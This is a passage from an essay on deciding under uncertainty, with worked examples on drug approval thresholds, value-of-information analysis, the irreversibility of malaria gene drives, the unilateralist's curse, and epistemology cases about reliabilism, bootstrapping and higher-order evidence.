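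The averages also combine patients whose disease differs in severity. Prostate cancer scores only 0.05 because most men who have it are not dying of it. A man with an advanced case has far more in common with the pancreatic patients, so a single threshold for all prostate drugs would serve him badly.

The model also treats the supply of drugs as fixed, but companies decide which drugs to test. Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat the approval standard as a deterrent. Suppose a trial costs \$50 million and approval brings a profit of \$1 billion. With a 2.5 per cent chance of false approval, a company with a useless drug expects to earn \$25 million from a \$50 million trial, so it does not apply. At 27.9 per cent, it expects \$279 million and has a strong incentive to apply. In this example, any rate above 5 per cent makes it profitable for companies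 to test drugs they know are useless. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) likewise finds that a good threshold keeps ineffective drugs out by making trials unprofitable for their makers.

This undermines the 50 per cent prior. If the regulator relaxes the standard because half of all candidates work, companies will submit more bad candidates, and soon fewer than half will work. How serious the problem is depends on how much companies know about their own drugs, and on how they feel about risk, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out. The true ideal for pancreatic cancer is probably well below 28 per cent. Despite all of these objections, the more modest conclusion still holds that the standard should be looser for lethal diseases than for mild ones.

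### Using a treatment while still studying it

Testing can continue after approval. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton rejected the usual practice of adopting a treatment only when its benefit is statistically significant. He argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected benefit on present evidence, however uncertain that is, and then decide separately whether more evidence is worth its cost.

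Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied this to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks, and the most important unknown was how long the benefit lasted. Thirteen experts' estimates averaged 78 weeks but varied widely. On Claxton's view, this uncertainty is a reason to calculate what a longer study would be worth, but not in itself a reason to withhold the drug. The calculation starts with the value of perfect information, which is the most any study could be worth.

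Suppose that a treatment has an 80 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 20 per cent chance of doing 2 units of harm, and that it will be relevant for ten years. A one-year study would settle the question. On average the treatment does 0.4 units of good a year, so adopting it beats rejecting it, but the study makes a large difference:

| Policy | Expected benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
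| Adopt, with no study | 4.0 |
| Hold off for a year and study | 7.2 |
| Adopt and study at the same time | 7.6 |

Adopting and studying together is best here. But if doctors and patients would refuse to join a study once the treatment was on sale, the choice is between 4.0 and 7.2, and the health service should hold off even though it expects the treatment to do good. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, treat this as one of two exceptions to separating the decision to adopt from the decision to study. The other is spending that the health service cannot recover, such as the price of new equipment. In the example, if adoption has an irrecoverable cost of more than 2 units, holding off for the study is better, because the health service can then avoid spending the money if the result is bad.

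In such cases they recommend approval "only in research", meaning patients can have the treatment only if they join a study. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* says that NICE, the body that advises the British health service on which treatments to fund, drew on this work for its 2013 guidance. NICE has had trouble with the alternative, approving a treatment on condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it, because it did not see withdrawing the treatment from patients as an ethical or credible threat if the manufacturer failed to do the research.

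The first exception applied to the COVID-19 vaccines within weeks. Once regulators had authorised them, it was hard to justify leaving volunteers on a placebo during a pandemic, so the companies offered them the vaccine, and most accepted. That ended the long-term comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Researchers then had to study how long protection lasted mainly through health records, where the people who chose vaccination differed in many ways from those who did not.

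## Gene drives against malaria: an act that cannot be recalled

Britain could stop giving AstraZeneca's vaccine to younger people once its risks became clear, but a *gene drive* would be much harder to withdraw. A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so a fairly small release could spread it through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to get rid of the African mosquitoes that carry malaria, or to stop them from carrying it. If a release proved harmful, the modified mosquitoes would go on breeding and passing on the modification.

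Delay also does harm. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in the WHO African Region, and most were among children under five.

### How a drive spreads

Mosquitoes have their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair, so a new gene on one chromosome normally reaches half the offspring. The best-studied gene drives change this as follows:

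- The modified chromosome carries instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to one particular site.
- In the cells that make eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the partner chromosome at that site.
- The cell repairs the cut using the modified chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.
- Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so almost every egg or sperm carries it too.

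Let $x$ be the share of chromosomes that carry the drive. If the copying never fails, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, then an egg or sperm lacks the drive only if it comes from a mosquito with no drive on either chromosome. The share in the next generation is therefore

$$x' = 1-(1-x)^2.$$

A drive that starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes is on about 27 per cent after five generations, 92 per cent after eight and 99 per cent after nine. Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes delays the spread by only about three generations, because the share roughly doubles each generation while it is small.

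An ordinary gene that gave its carriers slightly fewer offspring would die out. In Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*, the entomologist Birungi Krystal makes this point about modifications that reduce egg-laying, which would persist only if researchers kept releasing large numbers of modified mosquitoes. A gene drive can spread even if its carriers have far fewer offspring. While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier mates with a non-carrier and passes the drive to all its offspring. If carriers have a fraction $s$ fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, the number of carriers is multiplied by $2(1-s)$ each generation, so the drive spreads as long as $s$ is below one half.

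The leading design exploits this by disrupting a gene called *doublesex*. Females that inherit one disrupted copy can still breed, but those that inherit two are sterile and cannot bite. Few females inherit two copies until the drive is widespread, and by then the population cannot recover. Other designs leave the mosquitoes alive but stop the malaria parasite from developing inside them. In Tanzania, researchers working entirely in a contained laboratory have given local mosquitoes genes for parasite-blocking molecules found in frogs and honeybees (Imperial College London, *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*).

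### Designs that spread, stay local or fade

WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (second edition, 2021) distinguishes *non-localizing* drives, which are expected to spread widely through interbreeding mosquitoes, from *localizing* ones, which are expected to stay within an area. The *doublesex* drive is non-localizing. A few carriers that reach a new district on the wind or in a lorry can start the drive spreading there. The species it targets lives only in Africa but sometimes interbreeds with close relatives, so the drive could enter those species too.

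One way to keep a modification local is to make matings between modified and unmodified mosquitoes fail, so that whichever type is rarer tends to die out. If the two types are otherwise equally healthy, the modification spreads only where most mosquitoes already carry it, and a few stray carriers can't establish it in a new area. Another way is to put the gene for Cas9 elsewhere in the genome, where only the usual half of the offspring inherit it. That gene gradually disappears, and the copying stops without it.

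A "phantom" drive should also fade. In *A Single Genetic Tweak Stops Mosquitoes from Spreading Malaria*, Roberts describes how researchers in California and Maryland used one to spread a natural gene variant that makes mosquitoes very unlikely to be infected with malaria. The variant remains after the drive disappears, so this approach limits what people leave in the wild but does not make the main effect reversible. That may not matter much, since the variant already occurs in nature. Researchers have also bred caged mosquitoes with a gene that blocks the *doublesex* drive. Releasing them could halt that drive, but only by adding a second modification to the wild population.

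Local designs need larger releases, often repeated, in every district. A non-localizing drive would be cheap and would reach remote villages without anyone going there, but its spread also makes it very hard to recall.

### From cages to villages

In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*. The report found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive, but it favoured laboratory research and highly controlled field trials, with each phase depending on the results of the one before. WHO had already proposed such a sequence for all genetically modified mosquitoes. James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, set out how it would apply to low-threshold drives, meaning those that can spread from a small start:

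| Phase | Setting | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratories and indoor cages | Whether the drive works and looks safe |
| 2 | Large outdoor cages or isolated places | How the mosquitoes behave in natural conditions |
| 3 | Open releases of increasing size | Whether people catch less malaria |
| 4 | Routine use | Lasting effects and unexpected harm |

With a low-threshold drive, the second phase can turn into the third without anyone deciding it should. If the drive spread 20 kilometres a year, it would reach a comparison village 40 kilometres away within two years, and the researchers would lose their control group. James and colleagues therefore treat the end of the first phase as a major decision point, as scientists already do before releasing a foreign insect to control a pest.

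Cage trials have gone well. An early *doublesex* drive wiped out small captive populations in eight to twelve generations, and in 2021 it also worked in trials of up to a year in Terni, Italy, in large cages that imitated natural conditions, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*. In December 2025 researchers reported a version that also makes most offspring male. It eliminated caged populations without producing resistance, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*.

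Resistance is a serious concern because it defeated an earlier drive aimed at a different fertility gene. Mutations at the target site stopped Cas9 from cutting there, and mosquitoes with those mutations outbred the rest. The *doublesex* site is a better target because most mutations there also stop the gene from working.

No one had released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild by March 2026, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London, hopes to start field trials in Africa by 2030. Scientists in Tanzania are aiming for 2029, as reported in Nation's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria*.

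Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso shows how easily such plans can fail. The organisation had worked there since 2012. In July 2025, two national agencies approved a small release of modified mosquitoes that produced mostly male offspring but had no gene drive. According to Target Malaria, the team released the mosquitoes on 11 August, the authorities told it to suspend all activities on 18 August, and the research ministry announced on 22 August that it had ended the project. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the authorities sealed the insect facilities and said they would destroy the remaining samples.

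The government's reasons were biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. A local coalition against the project welcomed the decision, and the African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaigning organisation, accused the project of using intimidation and false promises to obtain consent. Target Malaria says it complied with national law and had the villages' agreement.

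### The value of postponing a release

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices like whether to build in a wild valley, where building can be postponed but not undone. Both papers showed that someone who treats the average expected outcome as certain will commit to the irreversible act too readily, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of waiting that comes from this learning.

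Suppose that a gene drive will gain 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and lose 300 if it is harmful. Releasing it now has an expected value of

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20.$$

That is better than never releasing it, which is worth 0. Suppose instead that the agent can wait one period for a perfect test of whether the drive is safe, and that this delay reduces the gain by 10. The agent will then release the drive only if it is safe, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 90 = 72$.

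Some of the difference between 20 and 72 reflects the cost of delay. To isolate the effect of learning, imagine that the agent waits but learns nothing, then releases anyway:

$$0.8 \times 90 - 0.2 \times 300 = 12.$$

The quasi-option value is $72 - 12 = 60$. It equals the expected loss from a harmful release, $0.2 \times 300$, because the test's only benefit is avoiding that loss.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses the term slightly differently, for the gain from waiting over the best choice available without waiting. By that definition it is $72 - 20 = 52$, which is 8 less than the first number because it subtracts the average loss from delay. The agent should wait whenever this second number is above zero. The first number can be positive even when the agent should release at once, because it leaves out that loss.

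If the delay reduces the gain of 100 by $d$ instead of 10, waiting for the test is worth $0.8(100-d)$. Releasing now without the test is better only if this is less than 20, which requires the delay to remove more than three quarters of the gain ($d > 75$).

Waiting has quasi-option value only if somebody does the research. Burkina Faso's government postponed a gene drive that was years away anyway, but it also stopped an experiment with mosquitoes that had no drive, so the modification would probably have died out by itself. If research elsewhere answers the remaining questions, Burkina Faso can still benefit from it. Otherwise the country has moved towards waiting without a test, which is worth 12 in the example, compared with 72 for waiting with one. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* similarly argues that Africa should neither rush the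 technology nor reject it before collecting the evidence to judge it.

### How long is too long?

The figure of 75 depends on the assumed loss of 300, so it is a weaker argument for patience than it seems. To convert the 75 into years, suppose a drive would be useful for 40 years, after which other methods would have ended malaria. Each year of delay then removes 2.5 of the 100, so the agent should be willing to wait up to 30 years.

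The same numbers can be expressed in lives. If the drive prevented half of present malaria deaths, a year's delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. This would be true even if the drive took a decade to spread, because all its benefits would come a year later. Over 40 years it would save about 12 million people, so a loss of 300 would be as bad as 36 million deaths. Removing a few species of mosquito seems unlikely to do that much harm. Federica Bernardini, a researcher at Imperial College London, told News Ghana that environmental studies suggest these species are not crucial to food chains and that other insects may fill their place. She works on the project, but its critics have generally spoken of unpredictable effects rather than a particular disaster on that scale.

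A more likely failure is that the drive spreads, resistance appears, and malaria returns among people who have lost some of their immunity. Resistant mosquitoes would also defeat any later drive aimed at the same site, so a careless release could make the best target site unusable. This failure might plausibly waste most of the 100.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the drive is harmful and $H$ the loss if it is. Waiting for a perfect test avoids an expected loss of $pH$ and costs $(1-p)d$ on average, so it is better than releasing now when

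$$d < \frac{pH}{1-p}.$$

The longest worthwhile delay varies enormously:

| Loss if the drive is harmful | 20% chance of harm | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 years | 6 years | 14 months |
| 100 | 10 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 months | 1 month |

An overconfident agent that puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent will think a two-year test is too slow, even if a harmful drive would lose 300. But someone who imagines an implausibly large disaster will accept decades of malaria deaths to rule it out. Most of the disagreement about gene drives seems to be about how likely harm is and how large it would be, and the fact that a release is irreversible cannot settle it alone.

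The number of lives lost by waiting for a gene drive is also uncertain. Zawya's opinion piece *Tools to end malaria are within reach if Africa leads* cites simulations in which drives reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes by 72 to 98 per cent, but other malaria-carrying species might become more common. Existing methods may also do more than expected. Burkina Faso reported just under 2,000 malaria deaths in 2025, down from about 3,500 the year before, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). If nets, drugs and vaccines halved deaths everywhere, they would also halve the number of lives lost by waiting. But WHO warns that drug resistance, insecticide resistance and funding cuts could reverse recent progress.

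### A small trial may mislead

A small gene drive trial, like a small vaccine trial, can miss rare events. If one carrier in ten million develops a mutation that resists the drive, a cage of 1,000 mosquitoes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing any such mutation over 12 generations. A release that reached a billion mosquitoes would produce about a hundred. Cages also have no dry season, and a two-year village trial might end before another malaria-carrying species had moved in.

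If a trial catches only a fraction $q$ of harmful drives and never flags a safe one as harmful, the longest worthwhile delay shrinks in proportion to $q$. In the original example, the agent should accept a delay only if it reduces the gain by less than $75q$. A trial that caught half of the harmful drives would justify a delay of up to 15 years instead of 30. A trial that caught one in seven would be worth a delay that reduced the gain by 10. But nobody knows $q$, and cage trials cannot show effects that depend on conditions missing from the cages.

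A field trial of a non-localizing drive could also escape and become a release. In the example, the trial is still better than releasing at once, but the risk of escape matters more to an agent that would otherwise hold off. If the drive is as likely to be harmful as safe, releasing it has an expected value of −100, and a perfect trial with no risk of escape has an expected value of 45. The trial is then better than holding off only if its chance of escaping is below 31 per cent. Starting with local designs, or with mosquitoes that have no drive, reduces that risk but leaves some questions about the final drive unanswered.

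### Deaths during the wait are irreversible too

Waiting for a result can also do irreversible harm, because children can die of malaria in the meantime. The OECD raises the same difficulty about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable government spending but allows warming to do irreversible damage.

The deaths are already counted at full value in $d$. It would be a mistake to count them again because they are permanent, or to add a penalty to the loss of 300 for the same reason. Irreversibility needs separate treatment only because it limits later choices. An agent that waits this year can still release next year, but it cannot reverse a release. The calculation therefore favours waiting when there is something to learn and the delay does not do too much harm.

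Waiting can close off choices as well. Trained staff leave, funders lose interest and villages that agreed to take part change their minds. A fair comparison would include the chance that a delayed release never happens. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent loses the ability to release while it waits. The value of waiting in the original example then falls from 72 to about 50. This is still more than 20, but in a closer case the same risk could change the answer.

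### When learning favours the irreversible step

In the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied, expecting to learn more favours caution about irreversible acts. Economists once hoped this would always be true, but some irreversible steps make later information more useful.

A more doubtful drive might be equally likely to gain 100 or lose 150. A country can release it later only if it first spends 10 on laboratories, staff and monitoring, which it cannot recover. If the country expects to learn nothing more about the drive, it should not spend the 10, because a release has an expected value of −25. If it expects a perfect test, it will release the drive only if the test shows a gain, which happens half the time, so the expected gain is 50. The prospect of learning therefore makes the irreversible spending worthwhile, with an expected value of 40 after the expense.

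Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the drive is safe once the news is in. Let $D(\pi)$ be the best the agent can then expect if it has already taken the irreversible step, minus the best it can expect if it hasn't. News moves $\pi$ up or down, but on average leaves it at the prior. So if $D$ is concave (its graph bends downwards), its average after the news is lower than its value at the prior, and learning counts against the step. If $D$ is convex (its graph bends upwards), learning counts in favour. If it bends both ways, the effect depends on the details. (Epstein's own version deals with steps of any size and uses the value of taking a slightly larger one.)

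For the original release,

$$D(\pi) = \big[100\pi - 300(1-\pi)\big] - \max\{0,\; 90\pi - 300(1-\pi)\}.$$

The first part of $D$ is a straight line, because an agent that has released the drive cannot act on the news. The second part bends upwards, because an agent that has waited can still choose, and subtracting it makes $D$ bend downwards. At a prior of 0.8, $D$ is $20 - 12 = 8$. Perfect news lowers the average of $D$ to $20 - 72 = -52$. This fall of 60 is the quasi-option value.

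For the laboratories,

$$D(\pi) = \max\{0,\; 100\pi - 150(1-\pi)\} - 10.$$

This curve bends upwards, and new information raises its average from −10 to 40. So the same country may have good reason both to delay releasing a gene drive and to start spending on the means to test one.

Quasi-option value may also be small in practice. The OECD found few attempts to measure it. A study of Costa Rican forests concluded that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. For malaria, it may likewise matter less than correctly estimating how many lives a gene drive would save, since that number is so uncertain.

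### Five groups that can each release a drive

A single agent that follows this reasoning can wait for its test, but several agents may fail to wait even if each is just as careful and, unlike the rivals in Bai's model, none gains by going first.

Suppose that a drive is harmful and that five groups could each release it. Each studies the evidence separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a release would do good. The drive stays in the laboratory only if all five get it right, so the probability of a release is

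$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

If one group on its own would release the gene drive 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of twenty such groups, deciding independently, would release it is 88 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one agent can act for all, the most optimistic agent makes the decision, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction for an oil field has often overestimated how much oil it holds.

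None of the groups needs to be selfish or reckless. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommended a principle of conformity, which says that a group in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. They described several ways to follow it.

The simplest approach is for the groups to share their data and arguments before anyone acts. A group that has noticed something the others missed then has a chance to persuade them, and the others can point out any mistakes it has made.

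A group that cannot talk to the others can still take account of their inaction. Suppose that 80 per cent of such drives are safe, as in the earlier example, and each group judges correctly nine times out of ten. One group favours release and knows that the other four have examined the drive and decided against it. Its own verdict is nine times as likely if the drive is safe as if it is harmful, and each of the other verdicts is nine times as likely if the drive is harmful. One refusal cancels the group's own verdict, and the other three multiply the odds of harm by $9^3 = 729$. The odds that the drive is safe fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 729 to 4 against, which means the probability that it is safe is about 0.5 per cent. The group should hold off even though its own evidence looks good.

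That calculation works only if the other groups decided independently. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people see what others chose but not why. In the simplest model, once one option leads by two choices, everyone who follows ignores their own evidence and chooses it too. Later choices then reveal nothing, and the whole group can settle on the wrong option. If only the first of the four groups had studied the drive and the other three had followed it, the optimistic group should count one refusal instead of four. That refusal would cancel the group's own favourable verdict and leave the probability of safety at 80 per cent, where a release has a positive expected value. This is a strong argument for sharing evidence as well as decisions.

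The groups could also leave the decision to a vote or a shared authority. The choice of voting rule makes a large difference. The last column of this table uses the original numbers, with a gain of 100 from a safe drive and a loss of 300 from a harmful one:

| Who decides | Harmful drive released | Safe drive blocked | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 10% | 10% | 66 |
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% | 55 |
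| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 79 |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 47 |

Majority rule gives the best results because independent errors rarely coincide. Giving every group a veto gives the worst, even though a harmful release does three times as much harm as a safe release does good. Vetoes create the curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic group decides for everyone.

### Objections to conformity

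Many useful ideas began with one person whom nearly everyone thought wrong, and a strict rule of conformity would have stopped some of them. This is a reason to limit the rule to acts that affect everyone and that nobody can undo. For example, a scientist who disagrees with her colleagues about how mosquitoes mate should publish her results, but not release a gene drive to prove them.

It is also possible that only careful groups would follow the principle. If four of the five agreed to act only with majority support and the fifth ignored them, the chance of a harmful release would still be a little over 10 per cent. That is far below 41 per cent, so the principle helps even when some groups disregard it, but it would not restrain the group most likely to cause harm.

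The 41 per cent figure holds only if the groups' errors are independent, but real gene drive teams read the same papers, use similar models and often work with the same funders. If all five relied on one flawed study, they would all be wrong together 10 per cent of the time. Having five groups would then add no risk, but a vote among them would not reduce it. Their errors are probably partly correlated, in which case independent checks of the shared evidence would be worth more than additional votes.

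Gene drive teams also need a regulator's permission, so countries are the more relevant decision-makers. In The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025), Charles Mugoya, who handles regulation for Target Malaria, says a malaria gene drive would not stay in one region because mosquitoes move. Moloo, a critic of Target Malaria, adds in *Cutting Corners on Consent* that high winds can carry them hundreds of miles. In 2018, 196 countries agreed under the UN biodiversity convention that anyone planning a release should seek the free, prior and informed consent of potentially affected communities. Moloo found that people on the outskirts of one village where Target Malaria planned a release knew little about the project. If everyone whom a non-localizing drive might reach has to consent, a release could require the agreement of much of a continent.

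Burkina Faso's decision therefore protects it only from releases on its own soil. Target Malaria is still carrying out environmental studies in neighbouring Ghana, where it has no approval for a gene drive. If Ghana allowed a release, the mosquitoes could cross into Burkina Faso, even though it expelled the project. A regional vote would do better on average than letting each country act alone or giving each a veto, but outvoted countries would still get the mosquitoes. UA.News reports that Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, has asked who would be liable for any harm and how anyone could stop a release. Governments could address liability with a compensation fund. To be able to stop a release, they would probably need to insist on a localizing design, at least for the first trials.

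## A clairvoyant and a pilot short of oxygen: whether an agent can vouch for its own reasoning

The five groups in the gene drive example could learn from one another's verdicts, but an agent deciding alone has only its own reasoning, and whatever makes that reasoning faulty may also stop it noticing the fault. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has two well-known thought experiments about this problem. In one, a man's clairvoyance never fails, although he has no reason to think he has it. In the other, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel, then learns that she may be too short of oxygen to calculate reliably.

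### Norman's hunches

In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant named Norman, whose hunches about distant events are always right. Norman has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One morning he gets a hunch that the US President is in New York, and he believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that nothing like a visual image accompanies the belief to support it.

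BonJour thinks Norman should not hold this belief about where the President is. Beddor (2026) sets out the argument in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. If Norman is relying on a belief that he is clairvoyant, that belief is irrational, because he has no reason to think that he is clairvoyant or even that clairvoyance is possible. Anything he bases on it is irrational too. If he does not believe that he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should drop the idea as an unfounded hunch.

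BonJour was attacking *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman had proposed as a theory of justification in 1979. In the theory's simplest form, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. This fits some ordinary cases well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of people who can tell male chicks from female ones without knowing how they do it. But the theory also seems to make Norman's belief justified.

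Reliabilists have tried several replies:

- Goldman's 1979 theory had an extra condition. A belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. That deals with a clairvoyant who has read the scientific evidence against clairvoyance, but Norman has read nothing on the subject.
- In 1986 Goldman proposed that a process must be reliable in "normal" worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about how things work. Clairvoyance fails this condition. But Keith Lehrer later described a man called Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a perfect thermometer that puts beliefs about the temperature into his head. As Beddor points out, people have no general beliefs about such devices, so it is unclear that the condition rules them out.
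- In 1992 Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that Norman's hunches resemble items on the bad list. This may explain why readers disapprove of Norman, but it leaves open whether they are right to.
- Jack Lyons argues that a belief like Norman's also needs the right kind of origin, in a system that develops through learning and innate constraints. An alien from a species that evolved clairvoyance would then be justified. Beddor tests this with an alien who was born without the power and got it from radioactive waste an hour later. It is hard to see why her beliefs should be worse than her cousin's.

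A reliabilist can also accept that Norman is justified. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour's case against such views relies on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be a responsible believer.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to an agent deciding whether to act. A reliabilist can call Norman's belief justified, but Norman still can't use a reliability he doesn't know about to calculate his expected loss. He can learn more about it by checking his hunches against the newspaper than from any theory of justification. Suppose he starts by giving himself a 1 in 1,000 chance of being clairvoyant, and that someone without clairvoyance would name the President's city correctly one time in ten. Each hunch that the newspaper confirms multiplies the odds of clairvoyance by ten. Three confirmed hunches bring the probability to about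 50 per cent, and five, which would take less than a week of newspapers, bring it to 99 per cent.

### A gauge that checks itself

Norman might try to test his hunches without buying newspapers to check them. He has a hunch that the President is in New York, believes it, and concludes from that belief that the hunch was correct. If he does this every morning, he will count every hunch as correct, whether or not it was.

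Jonathan Vogel described this mistake in 2000, using a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. She sees that it reads "full", concludes from this that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is right this time. The next day it reads a quarter full and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Using a source's own output as evidence that the source is reliable is called *bootstrapping*.

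Her reasoning is a problem for reliabilists because each step seems to pass their test. Her eyesight is reliable, so she knows what the gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, so she knows how full the tank is. The rest is simple inference. Vogel aimed the example at theories of knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* notes that it works equally well against theories of justification.

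Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is wider. He imagines someone who sees a red table, notes that it looks red to them, and concludes that their colour vision worked correctly. If people can know things through a source without first knowing that it is reliable, it seems they can certify their own eyesight this way. But if they must know that each source is reliable before relying on it, it is hard to see how they could know anything. Philosophers have proposed various solutions, but none is generally accepted.

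Probability theory makes it fairly clear what Roxanne did wrong, whatever one calls knowledge. A test provides evidence only if its result is more likely when the gauge works than when it is faulty. Her method gives ten matches out of ten in both cases:

$$\frac{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{gauge reliable})}{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{gauge faulty})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

If Roxanne began with a 10 per cent probability of a fault, the matches should leave it unchanged. If she instead treats them as ten real checks, each of which a faulty gauge would pass half the time, she divides the odds of a fault by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and her 10 per cent falls to about 1 in 9,200. In the five-number example at the start, an agent with a 10 per cent probability of a fault should stop acting without testing once an error costs more than 31. Someone who reasoned like Roxanne would continue until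 an error cost about 20,000.

Some self-checks carry information because they can fail. If the gauge still reads "full" after 300 miles, something is wrong with it. Similarly, Norman should worry if he has a hunch that the President is in two cities at once. Passing such a check is only weak evidence, since a gauge that always reads ten litres too high is still consistent. To find that error, Roxanne needs a second source, such as a dipstick or the meter on the petrol pump.

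### The pilot's calculation

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes a pilot who has done some tricky calculations and is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is very high up, where she is at risk of *hypoxia*, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement. People with hypoxia often feel fine, so she can't rule it out by introspection. Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident that she has enough fuel, even if she is in perfect health and calculated flawlessly.

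The altimeter reading is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well she is reasoning rather than about fuel. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with a new weather forecast, which may lead someone to expect less sun tomorrow but does not suggest that they misjudged yesterday's evidence. News of hypoxia does suggest that kind of misjudgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* mentions disagreement as another source, since a different conclusion from an equally thoughtful and well-informed person may be a sign of one's own mistake.

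Suppose that the pilot's reasoning gives a 95 per cent probability that she has enough fuel, but that pilots in her state who reach this conclusion are right only half the time. She can fly on or divert to a nearer airfield. If $q$ is the probability that she has enough fuel, flying on has the lower expected loss as long as running out is less than $1/(1-q)$ times as bad as diverting:

| Basis for her confidence | Probability of enough fuel | Fly on if running out is less than |
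|---|---|---|
| Her own calculation | 95% | 20 times as bad as diverting |
| One chance in five that she is impaired | 86% | 7 times as bad |
| The record of pilots in her state | 50% | twice as bad |

The middle row is for a pilot who knows only that she is at risk. It averages the two other figures, weighting the lower one by the chance that she is impaired.

Over the Pacific, running out of fuel is far more than 20 times as bad as landing early, so the pilot should divert whichever figure she uses. The choice of figure matters if running out means only an unplanned night at a remote airstrip, or if her calculation makes her much surer. If it gave 99.99 per cent, she would fly on unless running out was at least 10,000 times as bad as diverting. If she used the track record, she would still divert if running out was at least twice as bad.

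### The track record or the original evidence?

Elga and Christensen think the pilot should rely on the track record. On the simplest version of this view, her confidence should match her expected reliability, which here is 50 per cent. She has to estimate that reliability without relying on the fuel calculation itself. Otherwise she could treat her own reasoning as Roxanne treats the gauge, by checking her arithmetic at 15,000 feet, finding it correct and concluding that she has plenty of oxygen.

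The main objection is that this makes her throw away good reasoning. Her lack of oxygen doesn't change the amount of fuel, the distance or the rules of arithmetic. If she stays sure of the fuel and the distance but is only 50 per cent confident of what follows from them, her beliefs no longer fit together. Christensen accepts something like this, and thinks the most rational response in such cases may violate an ideal of good reasoning.

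It is also unclear which record she should use. Pilots at her altitude, pilots doing simple sums at that altitude, and the pilot herself on earlier flights at that height may all have different success rates. Reliabilists have the same difficulty deciding which process produced a belief, and have not agreed on an answer.

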